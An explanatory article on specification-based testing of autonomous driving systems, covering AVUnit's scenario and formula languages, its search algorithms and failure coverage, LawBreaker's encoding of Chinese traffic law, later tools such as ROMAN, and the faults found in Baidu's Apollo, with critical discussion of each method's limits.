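# Christopher M. Poskitt's specification-based testing of autonomous driving systems, compared with metamorphic testing

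## Testing a driving system in simulation, and how AVUnit describes a scenario

Specification-based testing checks self-driving software against written rules of correct driving. A tester describes a traffic situation, writes a formula for what the car must do or avoid, and runs the software in a simulator while a program searches for variations of the situation that break the formula. Christopher M. Poskitt, a software engineering researcher at Singapore Management University, has co-developed several such methods, including AVUnit and LawBreaker. Both teams tried their methods on Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Metamorphic testing instead changes the input to a driving model and checks whether the output changes as it should. RMT, a framework by Yao Deng and six co-authors (Poskitt is not one of them), uses this approach.

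### The software under test

An autonomous driving system (ADS) is the software that drives a vehicle. *Specification-based Autonomous Driving System Testing*, the 2023 paper on AVUnit by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, divides it into four modules. Localisation uses GPS and motion sensors to find the vehicle's position on the map. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect lane boundaries, signs, traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles. Planning consists of a global planner, which computes a path from the map in advance, ignoring traffic, and a local planner, which computes a collision-free trajectory around whatever is on the road at the moment. Control turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Other descriptions, such as the one in *MoDitector* (2025), treat prediction, which estimates where the detected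 objects will go next, as a separate module.

Only some of a driving system's software learns from data. Perception relies on deep neural networks, and Apollo also uses them to predict how other vehicles will move, but motion planning and control can be conventional algorithms. Faults can occur in either kind of component or in how they interact. A sound planner will still drive into a bus if the perception module doesn't detect it, which is one reason to test the whole system as well as its modules.

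Companies test whole systems on real roads. By Waymo's own count, its robotaxis had driven over 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Those miles are good evidence about ordinary driving but much weaker evidence about rare situations. In November 2026, California barred the same cars from its freeways after incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

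Driving more miles would help, but slowly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that demonstrating an autonomous vehicle's safety, at a 95% significance level and 80% power, takes over 11 billion miles, about forty times Waymo's total. The most informative situations are also often too dangerous to stage with a real pedestrian, but a tester can stage them in a simulator as often as necessary.

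### Scenarios and the oracle problem

A scenario consists of a map, an environment, the other road users and their motions, and the journey set for the ego vehicle, the vehicle driven by the ADS under test. Simulated vehicles that this ADS does not control are called NPC vehicles, after the "non-player characters" of video games. Testers describe scenarios at different levels of detail. "A car turns across the junction" is a functional scenario. Giving the car's speed as a range, say 4 to 8 metres per second, makes it a logical scenario. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a definite value, so a simulator can run it. It becomes a test case when the tester adds an oracle, the criterion for whether a run passes or fails. Fuzzing means generating many such test cases automatically, and AVUnit uses the results of earlier runs to guide this generation.

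The hard part of testing a driving system in simulation is deciding whether it behaved correctly, which software testers call the oracle problem. It is easy to say what a program that sorts a list should output, but a driving system can often behave acceptably in many ways. If the ego vehicle comes up behind a slow truck near a junction, for example, it may overtake or wait, and it may brake early or a little later. Many trajectories would be fine, and nobody has written them down. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) attributes the oracle problem in autonomous systems to the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour for every possible scenario, and *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still describes the problem as unresolved.

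Many earlier tools used a single fixed oracle, "no collisions", which detects crashes but misses a car that runs a red light on an empty street. A test can also be too easy to pass. Li and colleagues give the example of a green light that the ego vehicle can drive through without changing speed. The vehicle passes the test, but the tester cannot tell whether it drove appropriately or recklessly.

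One way to avoid this problem is to write down properties that every acceptable drive must have, rather than look for a single correct drive. AVUnit does this with a formula language called AVSpec, and LawBreaker does it with traffic laws. Metamorphic testing instead compares a model's outputs with one another.

### Who built it, and with what aim

AVUnit has eight authors, so its ideas are not Poskitt's alone. Yuan Zhou, then at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, is the first author and Poskitt is the sixth. The others are Yang Sun, Yun Tang, Yuqi Chen, Jun Sun, Yang Liu and Zijiang Yang.

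In *Research Statement*, Poskitt (2025) describes an interest in adapting traditional software quality techniques to complex systems such as autonomous vehicles, critical infrastructure and, more recently, AI agents. One of the guiding questions is how to fuzz systems that join software to physical machinery so as to uncover "rare (but feasible) scenarios that violate safety properties". The statement, dated 16 December 2025, starts its history of the driving work with LawBreaker, then covers tools that correct a planned trajectory during a drive, find the causes of accidents and repair driving behaviour. It does not mention AVUnit, although AVUnit fits the aim of adapting traditional techniques well. Its documentation suggests that even the name is adapted from JUnit, a testing tool for the programming language Java.

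### SCENEST, the scenario language

Users describe a scenario in SCENEST, a part of AVUnit, by writing a text file of short statements. Each road user's state consists of a position, a heading and a speed. Only the position is required; the other two default to zero. A position is given either as coordinates or as a distance along a lane. For example, `"lane_40"->50` is the point 50 metres from the start of lane 40. Coordinates can be measured from the map's origin, from the ego vehicle, or from the centre of the Earth, as in GPS. A heading is an angle relative to something such as a lane or another vehicle. Each kind of weather has a strength, given as a number between 0 and 1 or as a label such as "heavy", and several kinds can occur at once.

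A road user in uniform motion keeps one speed, while one in waypoint motion travels through a list of points, and the tester can set a speed at each. Unlike similar languages, SCENEST requires the tester to write each road user's motion independently. A starting position may refer to where the ego vehicle starts, but no motion depends on what the ego vehicle or any other road user does once the run has begun.

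Zhou and colleagues illustrate the language with a junction on a simulated map of San Francisco. The ego vehicle, a Lincoln MKZ, has to reach a point 50 metres along lane 40. It is noon, with moderate rain, a little fog and a very wet road. Five NPC vehicles and a pedestrian share the scene:

| Road user | What the script states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| npc1, a sedan | Starts 30 m ahead of the ego vehicle at 6 m/s, turns right through lane 759 at 2 m/s, returns to 6 m/s in lane 77 and ends 100 m along it | The path between those points |
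| npc2, a jeep | Starts 50 m further along the road than the ego vehicle and keeps to 6 m/s | The destination |
| npc3, a school bus | Starts 10 m along lane 38 at 5.8 m/s | The destination and the form of motion, which defaults to uniform |
| npc4, a box truck | Starts 50 m along lane 42 at 8 m/s and ends 100 m along lane 78 | The route and the speeds on the way |
| npc5, a hatchback | Stands across lane 36, 40 m from its start | Nothing: without a speed it stays put |
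| The pedestrian | Walks over the crossing at 1 m/s, through one intermediate point | The path between the points |

AVUnit completes the partial trajectories itself because, according to the paper, having to specify a whole scenario would overwhelm users. A user states the parts that matter and leaves out the rest. The paper requires only a map and a journey for the ego vehicle, and if the journey is left blank, AVUnit picks a start and a destination at random. AVUnit's manual also allows ranges in place of fixed values, such as a starting point anywhere within a rectangle or a speed between 1 and 10.

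The test generator treats the user's script as a seed. It preserves the ego vehicle's destination, since reaching it is the task under test, and the sequence of lanes that each NPC vehicle follows. Almost everything else can change from one test to the next, including speeds (the sedan's 6 metres per second is a starting value), positions along a lane, vehicle models, the weather and the time of day.

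### What a run leaves behind

The script does not specify how the ego vehicle moves, because the ADS determines that during the run. A complete record of the scenario is therefore available only after the run, as a trace. Zhou and colleagues define a trace as a sequence of scenes, π = ⟨θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ⟩, where each scene θ is a snapshot of the world at one instant. Each snapshot includes the map, the time, the weather, the ego vehicle's position, orientation, velocity and acceleration, and the state of every other road user, obstacle and traffic signal.

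Most of these entries come in two versions. For an NPC vehicle, θ(npc, truth) records where the vehicle really is in the simulated world, and θ(npc, perception) records where the ADS places it. Pedestrians, obstacles and traffic signals have the same double record. With both to hand, a tester can distinguish a car that hit a truck because perception missed it from a car that hit a truck which perception had reported correctly. The second case points to prediction, planning or control. (The team's own experiments on Apollo did not exploit this. The simulator, LGSVL, delivered its lidar data late, so the team bypassed perception and supplied the true positions.)

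The definition also restricts which sequences count as traces. The map cannot change during a run. Every road user must stay within the map's usable area, keep below its maximum speed, and pass through the waypoints given in the script. No two road users can start in the same place. NPC vehicles must also stay in lanes and cannot move backwards along them. The definition does not forbid collisions, whether between NPC vehicles or involving other road users.

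### Traffic that does not react

This last omission follows from writing the motions independently, and the paper's example shows its effect. If the lane is straight, the listed coordinates put the jeep at the pedestrian crossing about three seconds into the run, when the pedestrian is roughly a metre from the jeep's centre line. Neither gives way, because SCENEST cannot specify that either should.

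Other scenario languages have triggers, which make a road user act when a condition is met, such as pulling out when the ego vehicle comes within 20 metres. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that triggers can make tests more predictable and speed up testing. They say they left them out of AVUnit because triggers may limit what road users can do, and so make some scenarios impossible to describe. This reason alone is not very convincing, since an optional trigger would not prevent anyone from writing a motion without one, and they themselves propose adding triggers as an option later.

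The better argument is probably the one from automation. If every motion stands alone, a program can raise the truck's speed or shift one of its waypoints without touching any other line of the script. With triggers, a small change in one place may mean that an event elsewhere never fires. The authors report that companies including Alibaba and the carmaker NIO could write scenarios in OpenScenario, an industry standard, but often struggled to generate new ones automatically because they were unsure which elements they could alter. In the authors' comparison of SCENEST with six other languages, it is the only one with independent motions and the only one that supports mutation, meaning automatic alteration of a test. (They chose the features to compare.)

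When NPC vehicles move independently of the ego vehicle, one problem is that the ego vehicle can be blamed for accidents they cause. Let q be the state of the ego vehicle and s the state of everything around it. In fixed traffic, the next state of the surroundings depends only on the surroundings, sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ). In reactive traffic, it also depends on the ego vehicle, sᵢ₊₁ = f(qᵢ, sᵢ). An NPC vehicle in fixed traffic will drive into the back of an ego vehicle that has stopped properly. Li and colleagues cite one method with random starting states and constant-speed NPC vehicles in which all 1,109 accidents were the NPC vehicles' fault. They conclude that fixed trajectories are fair only where the ego vehicle has to give way. Reactive traffic does not solve this problem by itself. NPC vehicles in the tool AV-Fuzzer respond to the ego vehicle, but in a manual analysis of 192 of its accidents,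 151 were still the NPC vehicles' fault.

Fixed traffic can also miss failures. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, show an ego vehicle safely avoiding a preprogrammed NPC vehicle. When an ADS drives both cars from the same starting points to the same destinations, each adjusts to the other and they collide. No choice of waypoints reliably reproduces this collision, because the second car's path depends on what the first one does. A SCENEST user can approximate an interaction by splitting it into separate motions, such as a cut-in, but the timing works only if the ego vehicle arrives when the user expected.

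Later tools differ in how they control NPC vehicles. *STCLocker* (2025) puts several ADS-driven vehicles into one scenario but still describes the NPC vehicles as lists of waypoints. *STADA* (2026), another specification-based method, uses an autopilot to drive its NPC vehicles and adjusts their speeds at every step, slowing those ahead of the ego vehicle and speeding up those behind. This keeps the traffic close enough to affect the ego vehicle, but it is much cruder than having the traffic respond as a driver would.

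## Writing requirements and traffic laws as formulas a computer can check

AVUnit's users write specifications (formal statements of correct driving) in a language called AVSpec. AVSpec builds on signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for stating how measured quantities such as distance and speed must behave over time. LawBreaker applies STL to traffic law.

### From measurements to formulas

An AVSpec formula starts from quantities that AVUnit computes for every scene in the trace:

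- `dis` is the distance between two road users, or between a road user and a fixed point. AVUnit measures it between the closest points of their outlines, so two cars that touch are at distance 0.
- `spd` is the difference between two speeds. It is negative if the first road user is slower than the second.
- `vel` and `acc` compare velocities and accelerations, which have a direction as well as a size.
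- `diff` is the perception error for a road user, a weighted sum of the errors in position, orientation, velocity and shape.

Comparing a quantity with a number, as in `dis > 1`, gives a statement that is true or false at any instant. Temporal operators specify when such statements must hold during the run. G ("always") means that the statement holds at every instant, F ("eventually") that it holds at least once, and X ("next") that it holds at the next instant. "A U B" means that A holds until B becomes true. Users can restrict G, F and U to a time window and can join statements with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". For example, the AVUnit documentation includes a formula requiring that, at all times, the first NPC vehicle is at least 1 metre away and, if it is within 50 metres, the perception error for it is below 0.5.

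Zhou and colleagues give formulas for safety, traffic lights and comfort. The safety formula is

`G (dis_1 >= 0.5 & dis_2 >= 0.5 & ... & dis_n >= 0.5)`

with one distance for each NPC vehicle. In plain words, the ego vehicle must stay at least half a metre from every NPC vehicle for the whole run. The formula leaves out pedestrians, so a car could hit one and still satisfy it.

The red-light formula, slightly simplified, is

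`G ((light == RED & near_junction) -> (speed == 0 U light == GREEN))`

Whenever the light is red and the ego vehicle is within a chosen distance of the junction, the vehicle must stand still until the light turns green. A car that brakes smoothly and rolls the last few metres to the line breaks this rule, because it must already be at a standstill when it comes within that distance. A tester would have to make the distance very short or allow some time for stopping.

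The comfort formula, `G (acc(ego, (0, 0, 0)) <= threshold)`, means that the ego vehicle's acceleration must never exceed a set limit in any direction. This covers hard braking and sharp cornering as well as speeding up.

Of these three, the team tested only the safety formula, combined with a requirement that the ego vehicle eventually come within 2 metres of its destination. They left comfort out because they found it hard to confirm whether Apollo was to blame for a jerky ride. The experiments on Apollo therefore provide little evidence of how well AVSpec's richer formulas work as oracles.

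### Robustness

A yes-or-no verdict is enough to fail a run, but it gives a search program nothing to work with as long as every run passes. AVUnit therefore also computes the robustness ρ, a number saying how far a trace is from violating a formula. A positive value is the margin by which the run passed, and a negative value means a violation. The rules for computing it follow the structure of the formula:

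| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| f > c | f − c |
| f < c | c − f |
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A | the smallest value that ρ(A) takes during the run |
| eventually A | the largest value that ρ(A) takes during the run |

"And" takes the smaller number because the whole formula fails if either part fails. "Always" combines the results from every instant of the run with "and", while "eventually" combines them with "or".

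Zhou and colleagues give the example of a rule that the distance to an NPC vehicle always exceeds 3 metres, or `G (d > 3)`. The recorded distances are 10, 8.69, 7.32, 6.3, 5.4, 4.5 and 5.0 metres, and after that the gap stays above 5. Subtracting 3 from each gives 7, 5.69, 4.32, 3.3, 2.4, 1.5 and 2.0. The run passed, and its robustness is the smallest of these values, 1.5, which comes from the sixth reading.

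Suppose the tester adds a second requirement, that the speed always stay below 14 metres per second, and the car's top speed in this run was 13. The second requirement has a robustness of 14 − 13 = 1. The robustness of the two together is the smaller of the first requirement's 1.5 and the second's 1, which is 1. If the car had reached 16 metres per second, the combined robustness would have been −2, a violation, and leaving more room to the other vehicle would not have raised it.

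This minimum compares metres with metres per second, so it depends on the units. In kilometres per hour, the limit is 50.4 and the top speed is 46.8, which leaves a margin of 3.6, and the distance requirement now sets the minimum. Changing the units therefore changes which requirement the search focuses on breaking, though never whether a run passes.

### From the global view to the driver's view

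An AVSpec formula refers to particular objects, such as one NPC vehicle or one traffic light. A tester checking behaviour at red lights has to find the light's ID on the map and rewrite the formula for the next junction. Legislators write traffic laws for drivers, who must obey whichever light is ahead. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) therefore designed a new specification language around what a driver would see. All five had also worked on AVUnit, and they kept its scenario language, SCENEST.

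LawBreaker's formulas work on any map because they use variables such as `trafficLightAhead`, `isTrafficJam` and `stoplineAhead(n)`, which is true when there is a stop line within distance n. According to the LawBreaker paper, AVUnit could fully describe only the rules in Articles 45 and 78 of the Chinese regulations it studied, and gave only limited support for traffic lights.

The driver's view shortens formulas partly by moving legal judgement into program code. Article 52 covers junctions without traffic lights. Drivers must let traffic from the right go first, turning vehicles must yield to those going straight, and a vehicle turning right must yield to an oncoming one turning left. LawBreaker replaces these rules with one formula, which requires the ego vehicle to stop at the junction and wait until `PriorityNPCAhead` is false. The rules about who goes first are now in the code that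 sets this variable. The corresponding code for pedestrians computes the area ahead of the car, checks it for a pedestrian, and uses the distance to a crossing to estimate whether that person is likely to cross. A mistake in this code would change the verdict even if the formula were correct.

### Yellow lights under Article 38

Article 38 sets out what drivers must do at traffic lights. Its clause on yellow lights is a single sentence, which allows vehicles that have crossed the stop line to "continue to pass". Sun and colleagues turn this into two requirements that must always hold:

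1. If the light is yellow and the ego vehicle has reached the stop line, its speed must exceed 0.5 km/h at some point within the next two time steps.
2. If the light is yellow and the stop line is less than 3.5 units ahead (presumably metres), the speed must fall below 0.5 km/h at some point within the next three time steps.

The article gives no time limits, but the formula needs them because "eventually" on its own is too weak. A car that sat at the line for a minute and then drove off would satisfy it. The chosen limits are two steps for moving and three for stopping, and users can change them.

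In one test case that LawBreaker generated, the ego vehicle had reached the line when the light turned yellow, but it hesitated so long that it crossed on red. This broke the first requirement and the clause on red lights. In another generated case, the vehicle had room to stop but rushed the yellow light and caused an accident, which broke the second requirement.

The formulas add more than time limits to the article. The article permits a car past the line to continue, but the first formula requires it to. The second formula requires a car short of the line to stop, which the article at most implies and people in China have disputed. Harsher penalties for running yellow lights took effect in January 2013. According to Shine's *Stopping for yellow rule has angry drivers seeing red*, an official from the Ministry of Public Security said that a car already partly over the line could continue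 and any other had to stop. But a lawyer interviewed in *Hoping to see the light of traffic rules* (Yang, Jiang and Hu, 2013) said the law was unclear about whether drivers who cross the line on yellow should be punished. *Yellow Traffic Light and Traffic Safety* (2014) still found no definite answer in the regulations.

The second formula is close to the official's reading and has the same weakness. The state news agency Xinhua objected in 2013 that the new rules contradicted Newton's first law, because a moving car can't stop at once. A car travelling at 40 km/h that is 3 metres from the line when the light turns yellow needs nearly 8 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. If it drives on, as most drivers would, LawBreaker records a violation. Sun and colleagues describe the car in this formula as "a safe distance away" from the line, which is true only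 if it is already going slowly.

### What LawBreaker found

Sun and colleagues identified 60 rules in the regulations that constrain how a vehicle drives. They could express 57 of these as formulas, but the other three, such as the duty to obey ferry staff, were too vague. The researchers could test only 24 rules in the simulator, mainly because its maps lacked features such as railway crossings and arrow-shaped traffic lights. Each clause of an article counts as one rule, so Article 38 contributes three.

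Apollo violated 14 of the 24 traffic laws. Version 6.0 broke all 14, and version 5.0 broke 12. The team also reports 173 test cases that caused accidents, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. They attribute the difference to the deep learning model that version 6.0 uses for its decisions, which they think makes it drive more aggressively. This is plausible, but they did not test the model separately from the other changes between the two versions.

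Some of the violations were dangerous even when no crash followed, such as driving fast through heavy rain and fog. Others were only inefficient, such as standing still at a green light.

LawBreaker links an accident to a law if the accident and a violation of that law occurred in the same run, which does not show that the violation caused the accident. LawBreaker also uses SCENEST's fixed traffic, so the NPC vehicles may have been at fault in some of the 173 accidents.

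### The encoder's reading of the law

One objection is that Apollo may have violated the researchers' interpretation of Chinese law rather than the law itself. This seems right for some violations. It's hard to see which part of Article 38 a car breaks by waiting at a yellow light when it could have gone. The objection is much weaker for a car that drives straight through a red light, which is illegal on any sensible reading. Changing a time limit from three steps to four would not alter that.

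Traffic rules are ambiguous for human drivers too. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) points out that in a driving test, the instructor applies his or her own interpretation of the Highway Code when judging the learner, and that drivers' duty of "reasonable care" is ambiguous. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined", but argue that nobody can check compliance in simulation until the rules are formalised. A formula at least puts the interpretation in writing, so a lawyer or regulator can dispute a particular number.

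So a violation is best treated as a reason to look at the recording. Rerunning the tests with different time limits would show which violations remain, but Sun and colleagues don't report doing this.

### ROMAN

Later work has mostly tried to find more violations of the same kind of formula. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares its tool with LawBreaker and with ABLE, a 2023 tool that samples scenarios in proportion to how likely they are to trigger violations. Jun Sun, who co-wrote AVUnit and LawBreaker, also co-wrote *ROMAN*, but Poskitt was not involved as an author.

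ROMAN trains a neural network to write scenarios as sequences of steps, such as setting the weather, placing an NPC vehicle and giving it a speed. The network learned from 12,800 scenarios that LawBreaker had generated. A language model scored each kind of violation from 0 to 4 for both severity and frequency. The violation's weight in training is the product of the two scores divided by 4, so the network favours scenarios that lead to serious and common offences. A traffic police officer, two ADS developers and two test engineers reviewed the weights.

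The team ran all three tools against Apollo 8.0 in the simulator CARLA, with 81 formulas and four road layouts. They repeated each experiment three times. The average number of violations per scenario was:

| Road layout | ROMAN | ABLE | LawBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 9.86 | 9.12 | 4.90 |
| Junction of one-way roads | 8.07 | 7.23 | 3.44 |
| Junction of two-way roads | 6.41 | 5.94 | 4.11 |
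| Junction of a one-way and a two-way road | 7.15 | 7.07 | 6.78 |

The abstract gives ROMAN's lead as 7.91% over ABLE and 55.96% over LawBreaker, but these figures apply only to the junction of two-way roads. Across the four layouts, its lead ranges from about 1% to 12% over ABLE and from about 5% to 135% over LawBreaker. ROMAN was the only tool to produce a violation of every formula. LawBreaker missed four to nine of them, depending on the layout.

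ROMAN gets better results but, unlike LawBreaker, needs training, which took between 2.3 and 4.1 hours per layout. That time does not seem to include simulating the 12,800 training scenarios. At the 87 seconds per scenario that Chi and colleagues measured, simulating them one after another would take about 309 hours.

The comparison is a fair test of the search, since all three tools worked with the same laws, but it doesn't test the formulas. ROMAN's formulas still turn permissions into duties, as LawBreaker's did. Chinese law permits a right turn on red if nobody is in the way, but ROMAN's formula requires the car to speed up and make the turn. Chi and colleagues list five rules for which only ROMAN found violations on at least one layout. One is the yellow-light clause of Article 38, which they summarise as "Vehicles past the stop line may proceed on yellow". A driver who chooses not to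 proceed has not broken that rule. An average of nearly ten violations per scenario may therefore reflect strict formulas as well as bad driving, and one mistake can also break several formulas.

### Twenty systems on real roads

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, checked the legal compliance of 20 driving systems from research institutions at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads through 15 urban scenarios with virtual surrounding traffic. A monitor in each car's boot received the movements of the car and the virtual traffic in real time and compared them with the legal requirements for the situation.

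The team used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to derive these requirements instead of writing formulas by hand. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and used the model to identify which ones apply in a given situation. They then used it to sort the content of those provisions into things a vehicle must do and things it must not do, guided by wording such as "should" and "not allowed". This avoids much of the work of writing formulas, but it adds a source of error. On a separate set of recorded scenarios, the team measured how much the wording of the derived requirements overlapped with that of requirements written by people. The scores were 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, where 1 is a perfect match.

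In the road test, 85% of the systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing a double yellow line or changing lanes over a solid white one. More than half failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians on crossings. Jian and colleagues report that experts confirmed all the violations the monitor found. The objection about interpretation applies less to these results than to LawBreaker's, because there is little to interpret in a solid line. Since the team designed the scenarios to provoke violations, the results don't show how often such cars break the law in ordinary traffic.

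## Searching for scenarios that break the specification, and what was found in Apollo

Testers can use a formula to check a run, but they still have to choose the scenario. Zhou and colleagues designed two algorithms that vary the user's SCENEST script to find failures. One is meant to find as many failures as possible, and the other to find as many kinds of failure as possible.

### The failure search

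The first is a genetic algorithm, which keeps the test cases with lower robustness, then recombines and alters them to make the next generation.

AVUnit first turns the script into lists of numbers, one for each kind of quantity. For the San Francisco junction described earlier, the vehicle speeds become 6, 2, 6, 6, 5.8, 8 and 0. The first three belong to the sedan at successive points of its route, and the last to the parked hatchback. Vehicle positions become distances along a lane, and the weather becomes 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 for rain, fog and wetness. Other lists hold vehicle models, pedestrians, obstacles, colours and the time of day. AVUnit generates a random first population from the script and then repeats five steps:

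1. It simulates every test and records the trace.
2. It computes the robustness of each trace and saves every test with a negative value.
3. It sorts the tests by robustness and selects parents. For each parent, it draws one test at random from the lower half and one from the whole population, and keeps the one with the lower robustness. A test from the upper half can't win this comparison, so only the half closest to failure has offspring.
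4. It pairs up the parents and, with a set probability, exchanges values between them (crossover). Speeds can only replace speeds, and weather can only replace weather.
5. With another set probability, it alters a test at random (mutation). Speeds, positions and weather shift by a normally distributed amount, while a vehicle model or colour is replaced by another from the list.

Positions change by mutation but never by crossover, because a vehicle's positions only make sense in order. Suppose the sedan passes points 10 and 40 metres along a lane in one test, and 60 and 100 metres along it in another. Combining the first point from the second test with the second point from the first would send the sedan from 60 metres back to 40, and NPC vehicles cannot reverse along a lane. Mutation could cause the same problem, but AVUnit clips mutated positions to prevent backward motion. The paper does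 not explain why AVUnit couldn't also clip positions after crossover. Without crossover, the search can't combine good starting positions from different tests.

### Counting the ways to fail

A search that rewards only low robustness can find nearly the same crash hundreds of times. Zhou and colleagues therefore define failure coverage, which measures the share that a set of tests has produced of all the distinct ways to violate a specification.

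If a specification joins n requirements with "and", each of them can hold or fail, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Only the combination in which they all hold satisfies the specification, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to fail. For three requirements, p₁, p₂ and p₃, there are seven:

| Requirements broken | Formula |
|---|---|
| p₁ | not p₁ and p₂ and p₃ |
| p₂ | p₁ and not p₂ and p₃ |
| p₃ | p₁ and p₂ and not p₃ |
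| p₁ and p₂ | not p₁ and not p₂ and p₃ |
| p₁ and p₃ | not p₁ and p₂ and not p₃ |
| p₂ and p₃ | p₁ and not p₂ and not p₃ |
| All three | not p₁ and not p₂ and not p₃ |

If the three requirements must always hold, a run covers one of these ways when that exact combination occurs at some moment.

The second algorithm lists all the ways to fail and computes a robustness value for each after every run. A positive value now means that the run failed in that way. A test that fails in a new way automatically becomes a parent. Every other test is scored by how close it came to the nearest failure not yet found, and AVUnit selects among these tests as before, except that it now picks the higher score. Crossover and mutation are unchanged.

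For example, suppose the ego vehicle must stay at least 0.5 metres from each of three NPC vehicles, and the gaps in one run stay at 0.8, 4 and 6 metres. The robustness of "too close to the first vehicle only" is the smallest of 0.5 − 0.8, 4 − 0.5 and 6 − 0.5, which is −0.3. If no test has produced this failure yet, the run scores −0.3 and is a promising parent. Once another test has produced it, the nearest failure still to be found involves the second vehicle, and the same run scores only −3.5.

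### The experiment on Apollo

Zhou and colleagues took eight general scenarios from a report by the US Department of Transportation and set each in a single place on LGSVL's map of San Francisco. Five involve junctions, two involve changing lanes and one involves overtaking. The oracle checked only the two requirements already described, keeping clear of NPC vehicles and reaching the destination.

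Each run started with 20 tests and continued for 25 generations, for a total of 520 tests. The researchers did five runs per scenario and compared the results with those from the same number of randomly generated tests. Simulating one test apparently took 41 to 99 seconds on average, depending on the scenario, so a run lasted about 6 to 14 hours.

The table totals the failures that the researchers attributed to Apollo across all five runs. The coverage figures show the second algorithm's best single run.

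| Scenario | Failures, search | Failures, random | Ways covered, search | Ways covered, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: T-junction | 280 | 28 | 9 of 31 | 6 of 31 |
| S2: one-way roads | 4 | 0 | 3 of 31 | 0 of 31 |
| S3: two-way roads | 290 | 90 | 6 of 63 | 3 of 63 |
| S4: one-way and two-way roads | 0 | 0 | 2 of 31 | 0 of 31 |
| S5: stop signs | 72 | 0 | 7 of 255 | 1 of 255 |
| S6: lane change on one road | 915 | 86 | 14 of 63 | 4 of 63 |
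| S7: lane change across a junction | 561 | 253 | 10 of 63 | 4 of 63 |
| S8: overtaking | 544 | 290 | 11 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

The search found 2,666 failures in total, about 3.6 times as many as the 747 that random testing found. The researchers sorted these failures into 19 issues. The search found all 19 and random testing found 13, so the search's lead is smaller when counting kinds of failure.

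The failure search found no violations in 2,600 tests of S4, but the coverage search found at least one in each of its five runs, so the zero doesn't show that Apollo handles that junction well. Some or all of the violations found by the coverage search may not have been Apollo's fault, because the coverage figures include every violation regardless of fault.

Coverage in S5 is low partly because of how AVUnit counts it. The seven NPC vehicles and the destination give eight requirements, which can fail in 255 different combinations. In 240 of these, the ego vehicle must be within half a metre of at least two vehicles at the same moment, which is hard to arrange for most combinations of seven vehicles. Covering seven of the 255 is therefore a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. Coverage is more useful for comparing two methods on the same scenario, and the search achieved higher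 coverage than random testing in all eight scenarios.

### What Apollo did wrong

Seven of the issues arose at junctions and twelve in changing lanes or overtaking. AVUnit's *Specification-based Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, the project's website, describes a recording of each. Among them are:

- An NPC vehicle slowed to 0.9 metres per second in a junction. Apollo treated it as stationary, accelerated and hit it.
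- Apollo first decided to overtake a vehicle in a junction and then, two seconds later, to give way. It used at most half of its braking force and crashed. According to the team, full braking would have stopped the car in time.
- Apollo stopped before a junction where an accident had happened, then drove in anyway, got stuck and blocked other traffic.
- Apollo overtook on the side of the road meant for oncoming traffic, although it could have used another lane going its own way.
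- Apollo stayed behind a vehicle that had slowed to 0.2 metres per second, and took almost seven minutes to finish the journey.

Random testing missed the slow vehicle, the soft braking and the wrong-way overtaking.

Only seven of the 19 issues involve collisions. In most of the others, Apollo gets stuck or fails to reach its destination, and not all of these are clearly faults. In one, the car stops short because a stationary vehicle is about 5 metres beyond the destination. The team says Apollo could safely have gone further, which may be true, but stopping early poses little danger.

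### How much the experiment shows

The team gave Apollo true positions instead of LGSVL's late lidar data. This was a reasonable way to avoid blaming Apollo for the simulator's faults, but it meant that they tested prediction, planning and control rather than the whole system. The paper says of a collision with a turning school bus that Apollo "does not detect such a vehicle". Since Apollo had been given the bus's position, the fault must lie in what it did with that information.

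A violation wasn't always Apollo's fault. NPC vehicles could crash into one another and block the junction, or one could be stopped at the destination. The researchers therefore replayed the violations to check that they were reproducible, and judged by hand whether Apollo had behaved unreasonably. They attributed about two-thirds of the search's 4,043 violations to Apollo, but only 29 out of 100 in one S5 run.

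Invalid failures affect the search as well as the count, because the algorithm rewards a violation no matter who caused it, so one blocked junction can lead to a whole generation of them. Poskitt and his colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it had no serious consequences in their experiments, and they plan to filter out invalid failures. Their results partly support this, since the search found more genuine failures than random testing wherever either method found any. But 71 invalid violations in a single run suggest that a filter would help considerably.

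The oracle missed two of the 19 issues because neither broke the specification. People watching the recordings noticed them: the seven-minute journey and an abandoned attempt to overtake that could hold up other traffic. AVSpec could have caught the slow journey, because the paper includes a formula that sets a time limit for reaching the destination. Zhou and colleagues credit the oracle with finding the wrong-way overtaking, but neither requirement covers the direction of travel, so that test must have failed for some other reason.

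The 19 issues describe behaviour, and the researchers did not look for the root causes, so there may be fewer than 19 underlying defects. For example, Apollo hit one vehicle that was moving slowly and another that had stopped briefly, after treating both as stationary. The same mistake in the code could explain both collisions.

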